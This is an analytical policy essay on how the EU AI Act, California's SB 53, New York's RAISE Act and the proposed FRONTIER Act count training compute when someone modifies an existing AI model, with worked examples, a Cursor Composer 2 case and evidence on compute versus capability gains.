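The choice of measure matters for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Making the attempts can take more compute than adjusting the weights. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^24. A modifier uses 2 × 10^24 on attempts and 1 × 10^24 on adjusting the weights. Under the cumulative measure, the modifier has used 3 × 10^24 and is a provider. If only the compute for adjusting the weights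 counts, it has used half the threshold. The narrower measure seems to apply here because the base model is below 10^25 FLOP. However, it is arguable whether the attempts "directly" contribute to the weight updates, since the updates cannot happen without them.

The Commission does not count compute used for safety testing and other evaluations, for exploratory experiments that only informed the engineers, or for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs in reinforcement learning. It also excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from anything else on the internet.

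The exclusion of the teacher in distillation has larger consequences. Suppose that a modifier has a model with a trillion active parameters write 10 billion tokens of answers, and then fine-tunes a smaller open-weight model on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the answers take

2 × 10^12 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The teacher may have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, 5,000 times as much, and none of that counts. The modifier could transfer much of the stronger model's ability to the smaller one while staying far below a third of the smaller model's compute. Counting all of the teacher's training would also be unfair, because a student rarely learns everything the teacher can do, and thousands of students can learn from the same teacher.

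Merging is harder to fit into the rule. The Commission counts the compute that trained the combined weights toward the merged model's cumulative total, but it does not specify whether that compute was "used for the modification". Suppose a base model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, two fine-tuned versions each took a further 10^22, and someone averages the two versions' weights, which takes almost no compute. If the second version's whole history counts as the modification, it equals 100% of the first version's compute, and the person who merged them becomes a provider. If only the second version's fine-tuning counts, the share is 0.5%. The smaller figure makes more sense, because the larger one counts the shared base twice.

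### When the original figure is unknown

California's drafters dropped their percentage threshold because a modifier might not know how much compute the original model took. The European Commission still chose a fraction, but added fixed thresholds for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission normally regards a model that generates language, or images or video from text, as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

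Suppose a modifier uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to modify a base model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 2.5% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold of 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the modifier does not become a provider. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same modification exceeds it.

The fallback is almost always stricter than the real threshold, because each of its two values is based on the smallest amount of compute normally found in its class of model. For base models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the real threshold can be up to a hundred times higher than the fallback. For larger models, the gap has no upper limit. Small companies can also reach the fallback. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for an H100 chip, 100 chips would perform 3.3 × 10^22 operations in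 about eight days. The same chips would take about five months to reach the real threshold in this example.

Modifiers therefore have good reason to look for a figure for the original model's training compute. In this example, the modifier only needs to know that the original model took more than 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the compute used for the modification. A model with 70 billion parameters would pass that level after about 360 billion training tokens, which is very little for a model of that size. But a modifier who knows only that the original figure must be much higher than 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP cannot give an estimate within the Commission's 30% margin. Under a strict reading of the guidelines, this modifier would have to use the fallback, even though the modification is clearly below the one-third threshold. A sensible regulator would presumably accept a lower bound, but the guidelines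 do not mention one.

The rule gives original developers some influence over who becomes a provider, because people who modify their models get the higher threshold when the developers publish their training compute. Otherwise, small modifiers may end up with duties unrelated to how much they changed the model.

### Crossing 10^25 by modification

A different problem arises when a base model is just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose the base model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The addition is 22% of the original compute, which is less than a third, but it brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic risk category.

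The guidelines do not settle who then has the duties. Under the annex, a developer that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them, so the modified model's cumulative total is above 10^25. The Act's presumption applies to the model, but its provider has the duties. The modifier is below the one-third line, so the Commission's indicator weighs against treating it as a provider. The original provider has to monitor the compute it uses on its own model, and has no reason to know how much someone else uses. If the original provider had added the same 2 × 10^24 itself, it would have had to notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks.

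The Commission could still apply the rules to the modifier under the general test, by deciding that the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk. That would be reasonable, since the one-third criterion is only indicative. The decision would be difficult to justify on compute alone, however, because 22% more training does not obviously make a model much more dangerous, and a total slightly above 10^25 only creates a presumption that the model is among the most advanced.

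For a single modification, the gap exists only if the base model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding up to a third to anything smaller leaves the total at or below 10^25. Successive modifications by different companies can make it much wider. If five companies each add 30% of the original compute to a model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total reaches 10^25 FLOP, but none of the five has crossed the one-third threshold. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications by different people, and they do not make clear how to treat several separate runs by the same person.

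### The April 2025 draft

The AI Office's April 2025 paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, proposed fixed thresholds for modifiers. Anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model, and placed the result on the market, would be presumed to be the provider of the modified model. For models with systemic risk, the threshold was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier would also be the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original model was below 10^25 FLOP, the modification took the total above that, and the modifier knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original model's compute. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks, because the original provider had no duty to.

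The Commission dropped this condition from the July text without replacing it. The table compares how the two versions treat four modifications.

| Modification | Base model | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^24, known | Provider | Not a provider (2.5%) |
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^24, unknown | Provider | Provider under the fallback |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24, known | Provider, with systemic risk | Below the line (22%); systemic risk unsettled |
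| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26, known | Provider, with systemic risk | Not a provider (5%) |

The July version is more lenient in every row except the second, and the difference is greatest for small modifiers. The draft's threshold was 3 × 10^21 operations, which one server with eight H100 chips performs in about nine days, so a small firm fine-tuning a model on its own equipment could have become a provider. That threshold was a third of 10^22 FLOP, the AI Office's proposed test at the time for a general-purpose model. The Commission later raised the test to 10^23 because several of the models behind the lower number were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative.

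The AI Office had also proposed that a company's own modifications could create a "distinct model" above the same thresholds, which would need its own documentation and risk assessment. The July text instead treats these modifications as part of a single model lifecycle. It also accepts errors of up to 30% in compute estimates, whereas the draft mentioned only approximations that change the result by less than 5%.

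In April the AI Office wrote that it assumed "that no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk" as of that date. The July guidelines also drop this assumption and repeat only that few modifications meet the compute threshold. That claim is much safer, because a modification can use little compute and still make a model more dangerous.

### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

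A modifier who becomes a provider takes on the same kinds of duties as the original developer, but on a smaller scale. A provider must write technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

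The Commission follows recital 109 in limiting these duties to the modification. The documentation has to cover only what the modifier changed, and the copyright policy and public summary only the data the modifier used. Someone who trains an open-weight model on another 5 trillion tokens does not have to reconstruct what was in the first 15 trillion. A company building on the modified model may still need that information. It has to get it from the original developer, because the modifier's documents will not include it even if the original developer has not complied.

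A modifier that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and does not charge for the model needs neither the technical documentation nor the representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

If someone modifies a model with systemic risk and exceeds the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This will be rare, because even for the smallest base model in the category, trained with 10^25 FLOP, the modification would take 1,000 H100 chips about two and a half months.

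It is less clear whether recital 109 also limits these heavier duties. The AI Office wrote in April that it did not, and that the modifier would have to assess the whole modified model, using whatever information was available about the original. The July text omits this statement. It limits the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but for systemic risk it only requires the modifier to comply with the obligations of a provider. The Commission's FAQ describes the duties for significant modifications only as documenting the changes and the new data. The April reading is still more convincing, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, comes from its original and additional training together, and an assessment of the additional training alone could easily miss it.

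The modifier can try to rebut the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it regards them as managing the risk rather than showing there is none. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects this level to rise. Someone who modifies an older model that only just exceeded 10^25 FLOP could therefore have quite a strong case.

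### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Until 2026 it was hard to find a commercial modification that used close to a third of its base model's compute. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2. According to Particle's *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer posting as Fynn found an identifier in responses from Cursor's interface that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi in its announcement.

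Both companies have confirmed the connection. Sasha Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on code-focused data, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in an environment close to the real product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called its use of the model part of an "authorized commercial partnership".

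Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, put the base model's share of the final training compute at roughly one quarter, as Particle reports. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original model:

¾ ÷ ¼ = 3.

The EU's threshold is one third of the base model's compute, so Composer 2 exceeds it about ninefold. At the threshold, the base model would account for three quarters of the total compute instead of one quarter. Robinson's figure is rough and comes from an interested party. It also does not separate out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which might not count under the Commission's narrower measure. But the margin is large, and on the available figures Cursor is the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU, whether inside a software product or through an interface.

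Cursor might argue that Composer 2 is a specialised coding model, not a general-purpose one. The April draft would have supported this, because it gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that could fall outside the rules. In July the Commission removed that example and specified in a footnote that "text" includes code. Composer 2 also started from a general model, and programmers use it to answer questions and write plans as well as to edit code.

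According to Moonshot, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI, which hosted the reinforcement learning. The Commission's other examples favour treating Cursor as the modifier, since a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then places it on the market is the provider. Cursor chose the training and sells the result under its own name. Fireworks might look like the modifier if control over the weights were decisive.

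Whether Composer 2 has systemic risk depends on how much compute was used to train its base model, Kimi K2.5. Composer 2's total compute is about four times the base model's, so it passes 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than about 2.5 × 10^24. Composer 2 could therefore be above the level for systemic risk even if Kimi K2.5 is well below it. In that case Cursor would have to notify the Commission, because it is over the one-third line and would be the provider of the model, unlike the modifier in the 9 × 10^24 example.

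### Enforcement

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models with systemic risk submit their notifications and incident reports through an online platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A notification must include the estimated compute to two significant figures and the method used to estimate it.

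CADE reports that the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies during the first year, expected these to intensify after August 2026, and intended to use its formal powers when discussions were not enough. If a provider signs the Commission's voluntary code of practice, the Commission concentrates on whether the provider follows it. Providers that do not sign can expect more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's lifetime. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints against its provider, which may be the most likely way for the AI Office to learn of an undeclared modification.

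In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify the Act and reduce overlaps with other laws, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The European Commission's list of proposed changes included later deadlines for high-risk systems, lighter paperwork for smaller companies and a larger role for the AI Office in supervising systems built on general-purpose models, but no new rule for modifiers.

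Under the Act's transition period, a developer that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that the rules nevertheless seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes such a model after August 2025. A modifier that crosses the one-third line in 2026 may therefore have to document its changes, and could be fined for failing to, before the original developer has to document anything.

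## Cumulative compute in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's much narrower successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of its text with language from California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

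SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no separate category for derivatives. Under both, a model is either above the compute threshold or not, regardless of whose model it was built from. The earlier SB 1047 divided copies of a model into those that stayed the original developer's responsibility and those that became someone else's.

### A running total

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's $100 million cost condition.

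The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In the simplest case, a company keeps training its own model. If it uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model although neither run passed the threshold alone. The law firm Cooley warns developers about this cumulative effect in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

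California's legislators gave far less detail than the European Commission on how to count compute. They named reinforcement learning, so the compute a model uses to generate its attempts presumably counts along with the compute used to adjust its weights. They did not address synthetic data, merged models or margins of error.

An unmodified copy of a frontier model, or a copy inside a chatbot, involves no further training, so it has the same compute total as the base model and remains a frontier model. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, copy or change the model, or combine it with other software. Copying, changing and combining were the activities that produced a derivative under SB 1047, and SB 53 gives outsiders no duties for doing them.

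### A small change to a very large model

Suppose that a firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. At the price implied by Encode Justice's estimate for SB 1047, this would cost about $100,000. The new total is

2 × 10^26 + 10^23 = 2.001 × 10^26,

so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. The duties in SB 53 fall on a "frontier developer", however, and there are two ways to read that definition.

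On the broad reading, the firm is a frontier developer, defined as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The firm trained this model, which is over the threshold. It would then have to publish a report before releasing the model and notify the state of any serious incident.

But the definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold. The firm used 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the required amount, and another company used the rest. On this narrow reading, the firm has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, so it has no obligations.

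The broad reading would leave the words "has used" without effect, because every modifier of a frontier model would already qualify, and courts usually avoid interpretations that do this to a statute. It also strains English to say that a firm used computing power that another company bought and ran before the firm was involved. A defender of the broad reading could argue that the threshold's definition includes the original run, so anyone who builds on that run takes on its compute. The defender could add that the words "has used" and "intends to use" still have a purpose, since they settle the status of a company that has started a large run and not yet finished it, but that purpose explains only "intends to use".

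Other parts of SB 53 support the narrow reading. By 1 January 2027 and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions. One aim is for "frontier developer" to cover developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier", which suggests that legislators thought a person could develop a frontier model without being at the frontier. The department must also consider how easily people can tell, before they start training, whether the law will apply to them. On the broad reading, a modifier would need to know how much compute the original developer used, as it would have under the percentage test that the Assembly dropped from SB 1047.

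New York's amended RAISE Act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition of a frontier developer, including the words "has used, or intends to use" and the cumulative count of compute. The law firm DWT, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), tells organisations to check whether their own training exceeds, or is intended to exceed, the threshold. It adds that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether the law covers them, but it does not argue that a small fine-tune would bring a company under the law.

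### Frontier models without a frontier developer

The narrow reading protects small modifiers, but it also leaves some large modifications with no responsible party. The table applies it to four cases.

| Base model | Added training | Total | Frontier model? | Who is a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25, by the same company | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | The company |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^23, by another firm | 2.001 × 10^26 | Yes | The original developer only |
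| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26, by another firm | 3.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Both |
| 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25, by another firm | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Nobody |

In the last case, the modifier adds three times the original compute, the same proportion that Cursor reported for Composer 2, though the absolute figures are invented. The European Commission would normally treat this modifier as the provider of a new model. In California and New York, the result is a frontier model, but neither the original developer nor the modifier used enough compute to be a frontier developer. So nobody has to publish a report about the model or notify the state if it causes a disaster.

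The broad reading would close this gap, but it would also cover every small fine-tune of a model above the threshold. The statute's text contains no intermediate rule, such as a minimum share of the total compute.

Companies could also exploit the gap by dividing a training run among themselves. New York's law partly addresses this, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that planned the 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 runs together could therefore count as one developer. SB 53's definitions have no such wording, and they mention affiliates (companies under common control) only for measuring revenue. A California court might still treat two subsidiaries of one parent as a single developer if they had split a run to escape the law, but the statute doesn't require it to.

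### What the $500 million line changes

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

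A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. In New York, it must also provide a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. New York's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish its report but does not face these fines if it fails to.

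For most modifiers the revenue threshold doesn't matter, because it applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. On the broad reading, a supermarket chain with $1 billion in sales that spent $100,000 fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model would have to publish a framework for managing the risk of mass casualties. A startup that made the same model would only have to produce the short report. These odd results are another reason to prefer the narrow reading, under which neither company has any duties.

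On the narrow reading, the line matters to a company that spends heavily on retraining someone else's model before it earns much. Such a company, shown in the third row of the table, would be a frontier developer but would not need a framework or have to publish its risk assessments.

California legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the final votes. They also dropped mandatory audits and the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The sponsors in New York had wanted a threshold based on compute spending instead. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explains that many AI developers raise millions or billions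 from investors while earning little, and that companies in countries such as China generally have lower revenue. A revenue threshold therefore favours some of the developers whose open-weight models people most often modify.

### When a modified version needs a new report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include all of this in the model card or system card it already publishes.

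Neither state defines "substantially modified". A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Each large developer therefore writes its own test, and the state can hold it to that test because both laws require it to follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers have no framework and must interpret the phrase themselves.

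Whether a substantial modification requires a report does not depend on compute, so a brief fine-tune that removed a model's refusals could qualify, while a long run that slightly improved its translation might not. The laws define neither substantial modification nor the "material modifications" in the compute count. A developer must therefore keep two records of its later training, one to see whether a model has passed 10^26 operations and one to judge whether a model already above that level has changed enough to need a report.

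The duty applies only when a frontier developer makes a version available to third parties, unless the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate the model. A version that a company keeps for its own staff needs no report, but a large frontier developer must still cover internal use in its framework.

The text does not limit the duty to versions of the developer's own model. Read literally, it also requires a report when a company that has trained a frontier model fine-tunes and releases a competitor's open-weight frontier model. A startup that is not a frontier developer could release an identical version without a report.

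### How New York dropped distilled models

The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no cumulative count, but it covered one kind of model that SB 53 does not mention. Under its text, a frontier model was either:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million; or
- a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

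Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at average cloud prices, so the student's $5 million excluded the teacher's training. At Encode Justice's price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, one twentieth of the main threshold. The clause could therefore cover models that were otherwise far too cheap to qualify.

The bill defined knowledge distillation narrowly, as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a student as large as its teacher and a student that learned only one of the teacher's skills. Training in which the larger model only scored the student's attempts might not have counted as supervised learning. The teacher also had to qualify under the first part of the bill's definition of a frontier model, so the second part did not cover a student distilled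 from another student.

The duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. It would have needed to do this 17 times to pass $100 million. The clause mattered mainly to companies that had already trained a very expensive model and then distilled it into cheaper versions, because each of those versions would have needed its own safety protocol. (Cooley places the $5 million condition in the definition of a large developer. An earlier print by the New York State Senate had it there, but the bill that passed did not.)

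The 2025 text also barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and required them to describe how they tested whether somebody could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk. A buyer who acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its large developer. The amended law has none of these rules. It requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when a model's ownership changes, but a buyer that has not trained a model itself does not clearly meet the definition of a large frontier developer.

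Both houses passed the bill in June 2025. Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with a minimally changed SB 53, according to two people who had seen her edits and were cited in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. City & State reported that legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and a new oversight office with broader powers than California's. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the Legislature would pass the agreed amendment. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and she signed it on 27 March.

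Hochul gave two reasons. She wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). In a press release, she described the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind (Axios, 2025, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*). Tech:NYC (2025), a technology trade group, also welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

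These reasons support adopting California's text as a whole, but they don't explain why distilled models should be exempt. The distillation clause most likely disappeared because SB 53 had nothing like it. City & State lists the spending test and the ban on releasing unsafe models as major losses for the sponsors, but not the distillation clause. The complaint about specificity fits the clause fairly well, since the bill gave no test for "similar or equivalent capabilities".

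Under the amended law, a student model is a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The teacher's compute does not count, because training a student does not modify the teacher. If the student began as an open-weight model, however, the compute used to train that model does count.

According to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026), Hochul also noted in her message that a developer reporting an incident may describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. She apparently expected original developers to report at least some incidents involving modified copies, because the note would be unnecessary if none were reportable. The amended text does not repeat the point. It requires reports on incidents "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models, without specifying whether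 a model is still the developer's after someone else has changed it. It does let a large frontier developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Like the state laws, the bill counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its definitions do not mention distillation.

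The bill's definition of a frontier developer omits the words "the person has used". It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and the original training run counts toward that threshold. The firm that added 10^23 operations to someone else's model would therefore have a weaker argument that it was exempt. The consequences would be fairly mild. The supermarket chain would owe a transparency report and incident reports but no framework, because only "large" frontier developers need one. A developer is large only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, including fine-tuning and modification, over the previous three years.

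Unlike California and New York, the bill defines "substantial modification", the change that requires a new report. It means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. A company that sold access to a closed model and then published its weights would have to report again, even if it had not changed them. California and New York would not require a new report in that case, because their requirement applies to modified versions and the model would be unchanged.

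The drafters used the same term in the compute count, where the definition works less well. The count includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification", but publishing weights uses no training compute. The word "other" could also imply that fine-tuning counts only when it is substantial in the defined sense, which would leave out small runs that need no new risk assessment. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications.

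If Congress passed the bill, the federal definitions would largely displace the state ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill is meant to pre-empt. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

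## Does training compute measure what a modification changes?

California, New York and the European Union set different thresholds, but all of them measure a modification by the number of computing operations used to make it. This makes sense only if more compute changes a model's abilities more, and if changes in ability are what regulators should care about. Researchers have a good deal of evidence on how compute relates to ability. But a model's risk also depends on its propensities, meaning how it tends to use its abilities, and a modification can change those too.

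### The case for compute

A company can estimate training compute before training starts, from the number of chips it has reserved and how long it will run them. After the run, a regulator can check the estimate against the records. Benchmark scores can be measured only once the model exists, and checking them means running the tests again.

Pre-training compute also correlates fairly well with a model's ability. As developers increase a model's size, data and compute together, its test loss (roughly, how badly it predicts text it has not seen) falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes the link between pre-training compute and benchmark performance as "empirically robust".

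Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, used a scaling law to work out how much additional training makes a detectable difference. In the *Chinchilla* experiments that DeepMind published in 2022, loss was roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is training compute. The measurements varied by about 1%, so only a fall of around 2% clearly stands out from the noise. To achieve that, a developer needs

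0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. Pistillo and Villalobos round this up to 15%.

The same curve gives a rough check on the EU's threshold. With a third more compute, loss falls to (4/3)^(−0.15) ≈ 0.958 of its earlier value, a drop of about 4%, which is twice the smallest change the experiments could detect. The Commission's expectation that a third more training changes a model significantly is therefore reasonable, provided the modifier trains on the same broad mix of data as the original developer. But the curve is smooth, so it gives no reason to choose a third over a quarter or a half.

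Modifiers usually train on narrower data, for which there is less evidence. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment on a smaller open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on code with a small, a medium and a large amount of compute, then put all three versions through identical reinforcement learning. The lower a version's loss before reinforcement learning, the higher the reward it reached after the same number of steps. In this experiment, which used one recipe and one kind of data, more compute produced a more capable model.

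Defenders of compute can also point out that the alternatives have problems. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, call compute thresholds a crude instrument, but they think the same of benchmark scores and parameter counts.

### Large gains from little compute

The best-known evidence against using training compute as the measure is older than any of the laws discussed here. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. These include giving the model tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, adding software that organises the model's reasoning, choosing the best of many answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

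A five-point rise on a mathematics test and a five-point rise on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", in four steps:

1. Measure the benchmark performance of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Apply the technique and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model of the same family would need to reach the improved score without the technique.
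4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those benchmarks, the fine-tuning therefore improved the model more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute would have, while using about 0.1% of the compute first used to train the model.

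| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% |
| WebGPT (fine-tuning to use a web browser) | More than 13 on a question-answering benchmark | 0.01% |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% |
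| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% |

None of these would cross the EU's one-third threshold, or even one set at 15%. Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

The gains are narrower than the figures imply. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic and little else, whereas 20 times as much pre-training would improve almost everything. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT probably reflects how poorly a model follows instructions before it is trained to, more than any new knowledge. Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a lower bound, and they say they do not have high confidence in any single estimate.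 Some techniques reduce training compute but use more compute for each answer. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions, for example, takes about 200 times as much compute per answer.

Later work has found large gains that are less tied to a single task. In August 2025 Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pre-training to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

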